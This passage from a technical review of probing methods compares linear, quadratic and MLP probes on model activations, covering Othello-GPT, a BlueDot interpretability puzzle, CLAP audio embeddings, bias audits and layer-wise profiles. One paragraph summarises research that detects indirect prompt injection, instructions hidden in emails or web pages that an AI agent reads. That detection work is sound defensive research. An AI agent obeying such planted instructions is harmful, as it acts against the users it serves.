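| Black | White | 1 | −1 | −1 (yours) |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 | −1 (yours) |
| White | White | −1 | −1 | 1 (mine) |

In every row m = ct, so c = mt. Suppose the network stores m along one direction and t along another. A linear probe for "mine" only has to read the coordinate along m's direction. A linear probe for "black" would have to multiply m by t, but it can only compute a weighted sum of them.

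The values of m also average out to nearly 0 within each class, because black discs and white discs are each "mine" on about half of all turns.

If a researcher keeps only the positions where black is about to move, t is always 1 and c equals m, so a linear probe for colour works without relabelling. On white's turns, the same direction works with its sign reversed. Mixing the two sets of positions makes the signals cancel. Relabelling multiplies each label by t before the probe is trained, and the researcher can get t by counting moves.

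The MLP probe could do the multiplication itself. When m and t are each 1 or −1, mt = |m + t| − 1, and two hidden units can compute the absolute value. Its success on black and white therefore probably came from combining two linear variables, a calculation the network did not need to perform. The rules of Othello treat both players alike, so swapping the colour of every disc and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged. A network that predicts moves for both sides can use one set of rules for "mine" and "yours" and ignore who is black. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, or only to the opponent's.

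They then edited the network by adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at each layer. Flipping a disc this way cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 achieved by the MLP-based edits. Removing a disc cut it from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the MLP-based edits.

The earlier edits could succeed even though black and white were not the variables the network used. Since c = mt, the quickest way to change the probe's colour output is to move the activation along m's direction, forwards or backwards depending on t. Gradient descent through the MLP probe would have found that direction at each position. The edits were therefore good evidence that the network used the board, but they couldn't show that the code was nonlinear.

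Nanda and colleagues report 34% to 37% accuracy for their untrained baseline. A probe that always answered "empty" would be right more than half the time, so the baseline probe was probably badly fitted. This matters little because the probe on the trained network reached 99.6%, and the edits support the result independently.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) later found the same linear code in smaller networks. It reported that even a one-layer network plays legal moves about 95% of the time, and that linear probes read "mine" and "yours" from it about as well as from the first layer of larger networks. Linear probes accurately recovered the board from both the one-layer network and a four-layer network, but interventions indicated that only the four-layer network uses this information to choose its moves.

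### Two properties on one axis

The linear probe worked after relabelling because Othello-GPT already had a suitable direction. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a 2026 contest run by an AI safety training organisation, included a property without one. In the contest's network, a sentence encoder turns a short text into 384 numbers, and a small feed-forward network then predicts eight yes-or-no properties, such as whether the text mentions food, names a country or asks a question. BlueDot told contestants that at one layer, seven of the properties each had a direction and the eighth did not.

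The rest of the network computes all eight answers from the layer's 64 numbers alone. Since those answers are at least 95% accurate, the layer must contain all eight properties.

One entrant trained logistic regression and a small MLP to detect each property. For seven properties, both probes had an AUC of at least 0.995, and their AUCs differed by no more than 0.001. For "country", logistic regression had an AUC of 0.487, which is no better than guessing, but the MLP had an AUC of 0.987.

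The same entrant then ruled out the simpler explanations. No AND, OR or exclusive-or of any two other properties matched "country" more than 51.2% of the time, so it was not a logical combination of two properties, unlike colour in Othello-GPT. Assigning each sentence to the class with the nearer average activation was right 49.5% of the time. The length of the activation vector separated the classes better, with an AUC of 0.79, because sentences that name a country tend to have shorter vectors. Distance from some centre therefore mattered, but more in some directions than in others.

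The fix was a quadratic probe. The entrant reduced the activations to their eight directions of greatest variance (their principal components), added all squares and products, and fitted logistic regression again. The probe's score was

s(x) = xᵀAx + wᵀx + b

where A is a symmetric matrix that holds the weights on the squares and products. The AUC rose to 0.973. To see what the probe had learned, the entrant split A into its eigenvectors qᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ:

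xᵀAx = Σᵢ λᵢ(qᵢ·x)²

One eigenvalue, −8.47, was more than three times as large in magnitude as any other. Because it is negative, the score for "country" drops as a sentence's representation moves away from zero in either direction along the corresponding eigenvector.

This axis nearly matched the one found by the linear probe for "food", with a cosine similarity of 0.87. The coordinate is positive for sentences that mention food and negative for the others, and its magnitude is near zero for sentences that name a country and large for the others. The square of the food coordinate alone predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976. A correlation between the labels can't explain this, because all four combinations of food and country were about equally common.

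Another entrant found that using one axis was a slight simplification. In the best two-dimensional view, sentences that name a country sit in the middle, and a sentence's direction from the centre indicates both food and sentiment. Seen edge-on, this view becomes a line with the country sentences in the middle. Moving other sentences towards the centre made the network answer "country" 82.1% of the time, and moving country sentences outwards removed that answer 99.2% of the time. The other seven answers changed in about 1% of cases.

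The linear probe also failed only in a short stretch of the network. Just before the layer's ReLU, it could still detect "country", mostly from 53 units whose values were nearly always negative. The ReLU removes that copy of the information, and the next layer rebuilds a linear signal from the distance to the centre. A researcher who used a linear probe only between those two points could easily have concluded that the property was no longer present.

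The puzzle resembles Othello-GPT in that a linear probe should work if it is trained on only some of the inputs, such as the sentences that mention food. Among these, sentences that name a country have the lower coordinates, while among the rest the order is reversed. But Othello-GPT can choose its moves from "mine" and "yours" without working out the colour, whereas the text classifier has to output "country" itself. The classifier's code for "country" really is nonlinear, and its later layers apply a nonlinear function to get the output.

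This example shows that a network can use such a code with little loss of accuracy, but BlueDot chose it because it is unusual, so we can't infer from it how often such codes arise in ordinary training. One entrant trained a similar network with a penalty whenever a linear classifier could read "country", but didn't specify how the network should encode it. The network still encoded the property, with an AUC of 0.519 for a linear probe and 0.974 for an MLP. Another entrant built a network that moves "country" between eight units depending on three other properties. A linear probe was 64% accurate on this network, and a quadratic probe was about 99% accurate.

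### Hertz and semitones in CLAP

Whether a representation is linear can also depend on the scale of the label. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron that stores the square of a distance, the quantity Newton's law uses. The neuron's activation is linear in the squared distance but not in the distance itself.

Martel and colleagues ran into this choice with CLAP, a model that maps sound recordings and text descriptions into one space of 512 dimensions. They tried to predict the spectral centroid, the average frequency in a recording weighted by the strength of each frequency. They measured it in hertz (SC) and also in semitones, as relative pitch:

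RP = 12 log₂(SC / 440)

Relative pitch and the centroid determine each other, so if a probe predicts relative pitch well, the embedding must contain the centroid. The table gives R² on test data for five collections of recordings. It marks probes that scored below −1 as failed and gives no figure for them.

| Recordings | Hertz: linear | Hertz: MLP | Hertz: kernel | Semitones: linear | Semitones: MLP | Semitones: kernel |
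|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | below −1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Single notes (NSynth) | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech (VCTK) | below −1 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 150 songs (MusDB18HQ) | below −1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Mastered music (SonicMaster) | −0.06 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Martel and colleagues argue that the linear probes fail because the centroid, when measured in hertz, lies along a curved surface in the embedding space that no single direction can follow. They add that CLAP's sound input is already on a logarithmic scale, which could make pitch nearly linear, and that taking the logarithm spreads the target values more evenly.

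Some curvature is likely, since the MLP and kernel probes also beat the linear one on relative pitch, and frequency in hertz rises exponentially with pitch in semitones. But curvature can't easily produce scores this low. A linear probe can ignore the embedding and always predict the average, which would score about 0. With 513 parameters and at least 27,000 training recordings, a properly fitted linear probe should rarely do much worse.

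The exponential conversion from semitones to hertz by itself lowers a linear probe's R² only slightly. If centroids are spread evenly between 500 and 5,000 Hz, roughly the range for the white noise, the best straight line from semitones to hertz has an R² of about 0.93. A linear probe for hertz could reuse the direction that predicts semitones with an R² of 0.97, then rescale it and add a constant. That probe should reach an R² of about 0.9 on white noise, but the actual score was below −1.

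### Did the linear probe finish training?

The linear probe may have run out of training steps, though Martel and colleagues don't give this explanation in their paper. They trained it with AdamW, a form of gradient descent that divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so one step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most (0.001 here), however large the error. They don't mention standardising the targets, so the probe apparently had to output thousands of hertz directly. They mention scaling embeddings to length 1 only for the kernel probe.

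On MusDB18HQ, 80% of 34,000 recordings in batches of 256 gives about 106 steps per pass through the data, or 10,600 in 100 passes. Each weight can therefore move by about 10.6. The probe's output is w·z + b, and for an embedding z of length 1 with 512 coordinates, the absolute values of the coordinates add up to at most √512 ≈ 22.6. If the weights start near zero and every one of them moves the right way at every step, the output reaches at most

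10.6 × 22.6 + 10.6 ≈ 250 Hz

The probe's average error on these songs was 2,930 Hz, about what one would expect if the true values were around 3,000 Hz and its predictions had barely left zero. The same calculation for the other collections gives:

| Recordings | Training steps | Highest possible output | Linear R² in hertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusDB18HQ | 10,600 | 250 Hz | below −1 |
| VCTK | 13,750 | 320 Hz | below −1 |
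| White noise | 31,250 | 740 Hz | below −1 |
| NSynth | 95,600 | 2,300 Hz | 0.43 |
| SonicMaster | 164,000 | 3,900 Hz | −0.06 |

The three worst failures occurred on the three collections with the fewest steps. The calculation also explains why the other probes did not fail this way. An MLP multiplies two layers of weights, so the same number of steps on MusDB18HQ could take its output past 100,000 Hz, and the kernel probe takes no steps.

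The white noise result fits this explanation less well. Its target frequencies average 2,750 Hz, so a probe that can't predict above 740 Hz should be off by about 2,000 Hz or more on average, but the reported error is 1,451 Hz. The embeddings may have been longer than 1, which would raise every limit in the table proportionally. Even at length 5, though, the limit for MusDB18HQ would be only about 1,200 Hz.

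Martel and colleagues' test of smaller training sets supports the same conclusion. They kept the number of passes through the data fixed, so less data also meant fewer training steps. With 4,200 recordings from SonicMaster, or about 1,600 steps, the linear probe scored below −1 on loudness. It scored 0.89 with all the data, so a curved representation of loudness can't explain the low score. On reverberation time, the same 4,200 recordings were enough for a score of 0.73. Reverberation times lay between 0 and 2 seconds, a range that a probe's outputs can reach quickly, while loudness ran from −40 to −10 on its scale.

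The correlations are also consistent with incomplete training. On VCTK, the linear probe's predictions in hertz had a correlation of −0.29 with the true values, which Martel and colleagues interpret as recovering the centroid in the wrong direction. But the linear probe for semitones had a correlation of 0.88 on the same recordings, and semitones rise whenever hertz do. A probe whose outputs are still growing towards the right size could easily have a correlation of either sign, because it has hardly begun to learn the differences between recordings.

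In seven of the eight other audio models tested, the linear probe's R² was at least 0.2 lower for the centroid in hertz than for relative pitch, and in six of those seven it was below 0 for the centroid. Loudness information was clearly missing from three of the models, MERT, Wav2Vec2 and WavLM-Large, which remove differences in volume before or during encoding. Linear, MLP and kernel probes all scored about 0 or lower on loudness in these three. The nonlinear probes recovered the centroid in hertz from every model, so that information was not missing.

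Some independent evidence also suggests that CLAP's embeddings are fairly linear in related properties. *Investigating Timbre Representations in CLAP Across Modalities via Perturbations* (Hebbar and McFee, 2026) found that audio embeddings move steadily along directions for different qualities of timbre, and that some of these directions closely match spectral features.

Fitting a ridge probe with an intercept to the same embeddings, using the closed-form solution, would take seconds and settle the question. A score of about 0.7 on the speech recordings would mean that the reported failure came from the fitting, while a score near 0 would mean that Martel and colleagues are right about curvature. Until someone runs this test, a fitting failure seems the more likely explanation for the scores below −1.

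### Telling the three failures apart

An MLP probe did far better than the linear one in all three cases, but the causes differed. The labels were unsuitable in Othello-GPT, the code was nonlinear in the puzzle, and the linear probe probably never finished training on CLAP. A large gap between the probes therefore couldn't have shown which cause was responsible. Refitting the linear probe exactly is the check that takes the least work and should come first, especially if R² is well below 0 despite plenty of data.

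If the exact fit also fails, the matrix A of a quadratic probe can help with the other two. A code based on magnitude gives one dominant eigenvalue, as it did for "country". A product of two variables gives a pair of eigenvalues with opposite signs, because mt = ¼(m + t)² − ¼(m − t)². Finding such a pair in Othello-GPT would have been a good reason to look for a second variable, such as whose turn it was, and to change the labels.

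## Sample size and the cost of a richer probe

In Othello-GPT and the puzzle network, MLP probes recovered properties that linear probes missed. But when labelled examples are scarce, a nonlinear probe often scores lower than a linear one on held-out data, even though it can represent more functions.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians split a probe's expected squared error on new data into three parts:

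expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the part of the label that no function of the activation can predict. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of probes trained on many training sets. It is large when the probe family contains nothing close to the true function. Variance measures how much the predictions change from one training set to the next. A larger probe family usually has less bias and more variance.

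When a probe is fitted by least squares with no penalty on the weights, the variance of its predictions averages σ²p/n over the training inputs, where p is the number of coefficients, n is the number of examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose a researcher first reduces the activations to 20 numbers. A linear probe then has 21 coefficients and a full quadratic probe has 231. With 300 examples, their variances are 0.07σ² and 0.77σ², so the quadratic probe has lower expected error only if its squared bias is lower by more than 0.70σ². With 3,000 examples, that threshold falls to 0.07σ². The linear probe could therefore be more accurate than the quadratic probe at 300 examples and less accurate at 3,000, on the same activations and the same property.

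When activations have more dimensions than there are training examples, even a linear probe can usually fit every training label, and only the penalty on its weights limits its variance. A richer probe can't fit those labels any better, so it can differ only in its predictions on new examples.

High dimensions can also make two identical classes look different. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li drew 300 examples with 768 coordinates from two identical classes. The standard estimate of the distance between the classes was 3.24 standard deviations, which would correspond to an AUC of about 0.99. When they estimated the difference separately on two halves of the data and combined the results, the figure fell to 0.50.

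### A signal that only some inputs carry

Hai and Li mainly study bias audits, in which a researcher checks whether a language model's activations reveal something like a person's gender or religion. Audits often use pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "man" or "woman", so every sentence indicates the attribute being tested, whereas many sentences in ordinary text do not. To imitate ordinary text, Hai and Li mixed in neutral sentences about a "person" or an "individual" and labelled them at random.

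In their mathematical model, a fraction α of the sentences are marked, meaning that they contain the clue. The marked activations form two Gaussian clusters of the same shape, one per class. The distance s between the clusters counts standard deviations along the best direction:

s² = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ

Here Δ is the difference between the two centres and Σ is the covariance matrix of each cluster. The neutral activations form a third cluster of the same shape, halfway between the other two.

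The AUC compares one positive example with one negative one, which gives three kinds of pair. In the table, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal:

| Pair | How often it occurs | Chance that the best linear probe ranks it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Both sentences marked | α² | Φ(s/√2) |
| One marked, one neutral | 2α(1 − α) | Φ(s/(2√2)) |
| Both neutral | (1 − α)² | 1/2 |

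The second row has half the distance of the first because the neutral cluster lies in the middle. Multiplying across and adding up gives what Hai and Li call the purity law:

AUC_max = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

When s is large, both Φ terms are close to 1 and the law simplifies to

AUC_max ≈ 1 − (1 − α)²/2

The best possible AUC is 1 − 0.49/2 = 0.755 when α = 0.3 and 1 − 0.81/2 = 0.595 when α = 0.1. These scores look poor even though the concept is extremely easy to read from the marked sentences.

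Hai and Li tested the law on six models (four sizes of GPT-2, plus BERT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), with labels for gender, race, religion and age. Across the 24 combinations of model and label, s ranged from about 8 to 40, which is large enough for the simplified formula. With only marked sentences, the linear probes had an AUC of 1.000 in every combination. With 300 sentences and α = 0.3, they scored between 0.671 and 0.729. Hai and Li attribute the gap below 0.755 to learning the direction from so few examples. A linear probe can therefore score only 0.70 on a model that encodes gender strongly and linearly.

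Their sentences came from templates, which exaggerate the separation s. When another language model paraphrased them, s fell by roughly half. For gender in Qwen, it fell from 8.3 to 2.8, which would lower the ceiling at α = 0.3 from 0.755 to about 0.69.

### Why the ceiling also applies to nonlinear probes

No probe can predict a random label, so half of the neutral pairs will always come out wrong. It is less obvious that a nonlinear probe can't do better on the other pairs. The best possible ranking sorts examples by their likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an activation is under one class than under the other. For an activation h and a neutral centre μ₀, let u = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₀), which is a linear score. The likelihood ratio in Hai and Li's model is

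p₊/p₋ = [αe^(u/2 − s²/8) + 1 − α] / [αe^(−u/2 − s²/8) + 1 − α]

As u rises, the likelihood ratio's numerator grows and its denominator shrinks. Sorting by u therefore gives the same order as sorting by the likelihood ratio, so a linear probe reaches the highest possible AUC.

The proof requires the neutral cluster to lie at the midpoint. If it instead lay far beyond one of the marked clusters, on the same line, a linear probe would rank neutral sentences above the marked ones from that class. With α = 0.3, its AUC could not exceed 0.545, while a nonlinear probe could still reach 0.755.

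In 22 of the 24 combinations, the neutral centre lay between the other two along the direction that best separates them. The exceptions were religion in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, where it lay slightly beyond one of them. The linear probes still scored 0.722 and 0.716 there, as high as elsewhere. The three centres probably did not lie on one line, which would let a linear probe use another direction that puts the neutral sentences in the middle.

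Real text also violates the assumption that neutral sentences carry no information. Hai and Li took gender probes trained only on marked sentences and applied them to neutral sentences about occupations. The probes separated male-dominated occupations from female-dominated ones with AUCs between 0.688 and 0.873. If the labels in an audit followed such stereotypes, a probe could exceed the purity law's ceiling. Hai and Li rule this out in their experiments by using random labels.

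### When a null result means "underpowered"

A useless probe has an AUC of 0.5 on average, but its score on any one test set varies. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative test examples, the standard deviation is

σ₀ = √((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12n₊n₋)) ≈ 1/√(3n)

where n is the total and the classes are equally large. An audit can reliably detect a signal only if

AUC_max − 1/2 ≥ (z₁ + z₂)σ₀

For a 5% rate of false alarms, z₁ is 1.645. For an 80% chance of detecting a real signal, z₂ is 0.84, and for an even chance it is 0. Solving for α gives the smallest fraction of marked sentences that an audit can detect. When the signal is weak, this is

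α* ≈ 2.05(z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

When s is above about 6, separating the clusters further no longer helps, and the threshold for α becomes roughly (z₁ + z₂)/√(3n). With 300 test sentences, α must then be about 0.06 for an even chance of detection and 0.09 for an 80% chance. The table lists how many test sentences an audit needs for an 80% chance, calculated from the same condition.

| Fraction marked (α) | Best AUC, large s | Sentences needed | Best AUC, s = 2 | Sentences needed |
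|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.755 | 32 | 0.647 | 95 |
| 0.10 | 0.595 | 230 | 0.551 | 790 |
| 0.05 | 0.549 | 870 | 0.526 | 3,100 |
| 0.02 | 0.520 | 5,300 | 0.510 | 19,000 |

These numbers are underestimates because they apply to a probe that already has the best direction. On artificial data, Hai and Li's trained probes needed an α about 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical threshold, which requires four to six times as many sentences. Cross-validation requires still more sentences because probes trained on overlapping data make related errors. Hai and Li multiply σ₀ by 1.4 to allow for this, which nearly doubles the number of sentences required.

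If a probe finds nothing in an audit below the sample-size threshold, the researcher should report the audit as underpowered, because the result would look much the same whether or not the model encodes the concept.

### Kernel and MLP probes in the same audit

Hai and Li then repeated the audit with two nonlinear probes, a support vector machine with an RBF kernel and an MLP with 64 hidden units. They tested 72 settings, covering all 24 combinations of model and concept at three values of α (0.1, 0.3 and 1), with 300 sentences in each setting.

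| Probe | Median change in AUC from linear | Settings with a gain above 0.005 | Settings with a detected signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | – | – | 69 |
| RBF kernel | −0.068 | 0 | 46 |
| MLP | −0.015 | 4 | 53 |

A median loss of 0.015 could make the MLP lose 16 detections because, in some settings, the highest possible AUC was barely above the detection threshold. With 300 sentences, Hai and Li's test requires an AUC of about 0.577. At α = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.595, so a probe that falls 0.02 short of it misses the signal. Most of the lost detections were probably at this value of α.

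All four of the MLP's gains came at α = 0.3, and three were on BERT. The largest was 0.035, for religion. BERT's linear probes also fell furthest below the purity law. Hai and Li therefore suggest trying a nonlinear probe only when the linear one falls clearly short of its predicted score.

They also tested whether curvature would give the nonlinear probes an advantage, by placing two classes around two points on an artificial sphere. A linear probe can use only the straight-line distance through the sphere, while a nonlinear probe might in principle use the longer distance along its surface. On a sphere of radius 0.5, two points 1.5 apart along the surface are only 1.0 apart in a straight line.

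Neither nonlinear probe beat the linear one where the two distances differed enough to matter. Hai and Li also built an ideal classifier that was given the sphere and both centres and compared distances along the surface. In one case its AUC was 0.934, against 0.933 for the linear probe. The noise pushed points off the sphere in every direction, and on such a small sphere this destroyed most of the extra information.

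The spheres are a narrow test of nonlinear structure, because each class forms one compact group and a flat cut can separate the two, unlike the country sentences in the puzzle network. The bias labels are also easy for a linear probe, as the perfect scores at α = 1 show. Hai and Li's experiment therefore measures the disadvantage of a richer probe when there is almost nothing nonlinear to find.

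Part of that loss may come from running both nonlinear probes at fixed default settings. The kernel's width matters a great deal when activations have hundreds of coordinates. The linear probe's penalty was also fixed, but its default happened to work well. The MLP's loss of 0.015 is probably a fair estimate of how much a richer probe loses at this sample size, but a tuned kernel might lose much less than 0.068.

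### Five probe families on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tuned their probes more carefully in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or a sentence is grammatical, and probed the activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token. Besides logistic regression, they tried regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, XGBoost (which sums the outputs of many small decision trees) and MLPs. They used validation data to choose among ten settings of each.

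With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, logistic regression had the best test AUC on more datasets than any other type of probe. Gemma's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so even the largest training set had fewer examples than dimensions.

The paper mainly tested whether sparse autoencoders improve probing. A sparse autoencoder is a network, trained without labels on a large amount of text, that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. A probe on these features is nonlinear in the original activation because the autoencoder sets weak features to zero, so the probe might gain flexibility without needing more labels. The table gives the results for each kind of data.

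| Data regime | What varied | Probes without the autoencoder | Effect of the autoencoder's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: balanced classes, up to 1,024 examples | Best of the five families | Slightly lower AUC |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | Best of the five families | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive | Best of the five families | No average gain |
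| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of training labels flipped | Logistic regression | Lower AUC on average |
| Shifted test data | Eight tasks with changes such as translation | Logistic regression | Often lower AUC |

For the tests with wrong labels and shifted test data, Kantamneni and colleagues used only logistic regression, because they could no longer rely on validation data to choose the best type of probe. Those experiments therefore can't show how an MLP or XGBoost would have done.

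In one of the shifted tasks, a single autoencoder feature almost perfectly identified English texts that mentioned a living room. When the texts were translated into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature responded mainly to the English words.

With very small samples, the researcher also can't tell which probe is best. Kantamneni and colleagues used leave-two-out validation for 4 to 12 examples, six-fold cross-validation for 13 to 128, and a single 80/20 split for more than 128. With the smallest training sets, most methods had a perfect validation score, so a tie-breaking rule determined the choice.

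### Two cases where MLPs did worse

In reinforcement learning, the label a probe predicts can be a number. A language model attempts a problem and receives a reward if its answer is correct. The training works better with a good estimate of how often the model would solve each problem. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, predicted this rate with a ridge probe on Qwen3-4B's activations, plus a few measures of the model's uncertainty. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.834 with the measured success rate on new problems.

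They then tried seven MLPs with one to nine hidden layers. The correlations ranged from 0.754 to 0.814, so none matched ridge. More layers did not help consistently. With 512 units per layer, the correlation was 0.778 for one hidden layer, 0.763 for seven and 0.814 for nine, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of depth.

The best MLP had a lower average error than ridge, 0.117 against 0.124, so the ranking depended on the measure. A probe with small errors on most problems can still have a lower correlation if it misses a few badly. In a related comparison, Choi and colleagues used 4,096 training examples. Each input combined two activations of 2,560 numbers, so the inputs again had more dimensions (5,120) than there were examples.

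Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to detect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. They tested the probes on attack types, tasks and agent instructions that were all missing from the training data. On four layers of Qwen3-8B, linear probes had AUCs between 0.948 and 0.972, with a mean of 0.964. MLPs scored between 0.892 and 0.947. An MLP variant with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, averaged 0.897 and fell as low as 0.810.

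The full training set for this model had about 32,000 examples, so a shortage of individual examples can't explain this result. But those examples came from only eight combinations of task, attack and instructions, and an MLP has more ways than a linear probe to fit peculiarities of those eight that don't carry over to new ones. Giving the linear probe three neighbouring layers instead of one also lowered its mean, from 0.964 to 0.956, although the extra layers can only add information.

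Dong and colleagues saw the same problem in linear probes trained on few examples. The AUC rose quickly on the training data but lagged on new attacks, and the gap narrowed as they added examples. With 256 examples, the probe reached an AUC of 0.909 on new attacks.

Sometimes even logistic regression is too flexible. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* compared it with a probe that uses only the difference between the average activations of true and false medical statements. Both probes were trained on textbook language. The simpler probe's mean AUC was 0.070 higher on the writing style furthest from textbook language.

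### When more data changes the winner

The ranking reverses in an image study. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained linear and MLP probes on pictures covering between 25% and 93% of the possible combinations of properties. The table gives their accuracy on two versions of ResNet-50, an image network, one trained on labelled photographs (ImageNet) and the other on unlabelled ones (DINO).

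| Combinations covered | ImageNet: linear | ImageNet: MLP | DINO: linear | DINO: MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 93% | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

On the ImageNet network, the linear probe did better when the data covered 25% of the combinations, but the MLP did better at 93%. On the DINO network, the MLP did better from the start, and its lead grew from 0.07 to 0.12 as coverage increased. These activations probably hold information that a linear probe can't read, and more varied data let the MLP use more of it.

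In other fields, the choice of probe made little difference. *GENEB* (2026) compared the two kinds of probe on 11 models of DNA sequences and 13 tasks. The MLP's mean score was 0.011 higher on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, and the five best models ranked in the same order with both. *SwordBench* (2026) found that logistic regression and a linear support vector machine identified concepts in images about as well as an RBF support vector machine.

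### How to compare probe families fairly

Researchers should compare probe families at several training sizes, such as 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 examples. They should tune each family equally well and score every probe on the same test set. If the nonlinear probe scores lower than the linear one on small training sets but matches it on larger ones, variance explains the early deficit. If it scores higher and its lead keeps growing with more data, the linear family probably fails to capture some relevant information, though the researcher still has to check that the nonlinear probe hasn't memorised words. The comparison should also cover more than one layer, since the best layer may differ between families.

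Trying the same number of settings for two probes may not tune them equally well. In Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison, ten values of one penalty cover the whole useful range for logistic regression. Their MLP had three possible depths, three widths, five learning rates and five weight decay strengths, or 225 combinations, so ten random draws covered about 4% of them.

Optimiser settings can matter as much as the probe family. When Dong and colleagues raised the learning rate of their linear probe from 0.0001 to 0.003, its mean AUC on new attacks fell from 0.969 to 0.919. That drop is about as large as the gap between their linear and MLP probes, and they report a learning-rate search only for the linear one. Each probe also needs enough training steps at every sample size, because an undertrained probe, as CLAP probably was, can look like one that had too little data.

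The test set should differ from the training set in the same way that future data will. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) adds a useful check by also running both probes on a simple baseline, vectors that only record which words a caption contains. On these vectors, logistic regression scored 0.359 for spatial relations and an MLP scored 0.218. An MLP that scores lower than logistic regression on the baseline may also score lower on activations for the same reason, whatever the network encodes.

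## Whether the probe family changes the layer where a concept appears

The 25-model study by Li and Subramani is the closest direct test of whether a different probe would place a concept at a different layer. It covered English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. The 2025 preprint also included forest probes for inflection, but the version published in July 2026 describes only ridge and MLP probes.

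### Inflection looks stable to two probes and fading to the third

The English inflection task has eight classes, and always answering "singular" would be right for 36% of words. The published tables list accuracy at five depths, from the first layer (0%) to the last (100%). The ridge probe scored between 0.90 and 0.98 at every depth in all 20 models, and the MLP probe scored between 0.90 and 0.99, apart from three low scores that probably came from failed training.

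The forests scored between 0.65 and 0.90, and their accuracy fell with depth. In the last layer, where the forests did worst, ridge still scored at least 0.91. The models therefore do not gradually discard inflection, although a researcher who used only forests would conclude that they do.

More likely, the arrangement of the information changes. Forests would lose accuracy if later layers spread inflection over more coordinates. Randomly rotating each layer's activations before fitting the forests would test this. If the early layers then scored as badly as the late ones, the choice of axes would explain the decline.

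### Shifted curves, moved peaks and reversed trends

Early studies of BERT and GPT-2 used layer profiles to place word forms in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning in the upper layers. Changing the probe can raise or lower the whole curve, move its peak to another layer, or turn a rising trend into a falling one. Only the last two affect the claim about location, because raising or lowering the whole curve leaves the order of the layers unchanged.

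Two of Li and Subramani's English results show the difference.

| Model and property | Probe | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, inflection | Ridge | 0.934 | 0.971 | 0.977 | 0.966 | 0.951 |
| BERT Base, inflection | MLP | 0.941 | 0.978 | 0.983 | 0.975 | 0.960 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, word identity | Ridge | 0.845 | 0.799 | 0.610 | 0.654 | 0.599 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, word identity | MLP | 0.792 | 0.959 | 0.901 | 0.886 | 0.731 |

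On BERT Base, the MLP scores between 0.006 and 0.009 higher than ridge at every depth, and both curves peak in the middle. Even this nearly uniform shift could mislead someone who locates a concept by a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.975, they would find inflection at one of the five depths using ridge and at three using the MLP.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the peak moves from the first layer to a quarter of the way up. In general, let s(ℓ) be the linear probe's score at layer ℓ and g(ℓ) the nonlinear gap there. If the linear curve peaks at layer a, the nonlinear curve is higher at another layer b when

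g(b) − g(a) > s(a) − s(b)

Whether the probe family changes the layer where the probe score peaks therefore depends on how much the gap varies between layers, relative to how sharp the linear peak is, and not on the gap's average size. For Qwen, the gap is −0.053 at the first layer and 0.160 at a quarter of the depth. The difference of 0.213 exceeds ridge's lead of 0.046 at the first layer.

The choice of probe also reverses the trend in accuracy over most of this network. Between the first layer and three-quarters depth, ridge accuracy falls from 0.845 to 0.654, while MLP accuracy rises from 0.792 to 0.886. Some of that rise may come from a badly trained MLP at the first layer. But every held-out score is evidence of what a probe can read, so it makes sense to take the higher score at each depth. In order of depth, those scores are 0.845, 0.959, 0.901, 0.886 and 0.731, and the peak is still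 at a quarter depth.

### Where word identity is lost

Word identity here means the lemma (the dictionary form). The forests were never part of this comparison. Averaging the published English scores over the 20 models gives this profile:

| Probe | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| MLP | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

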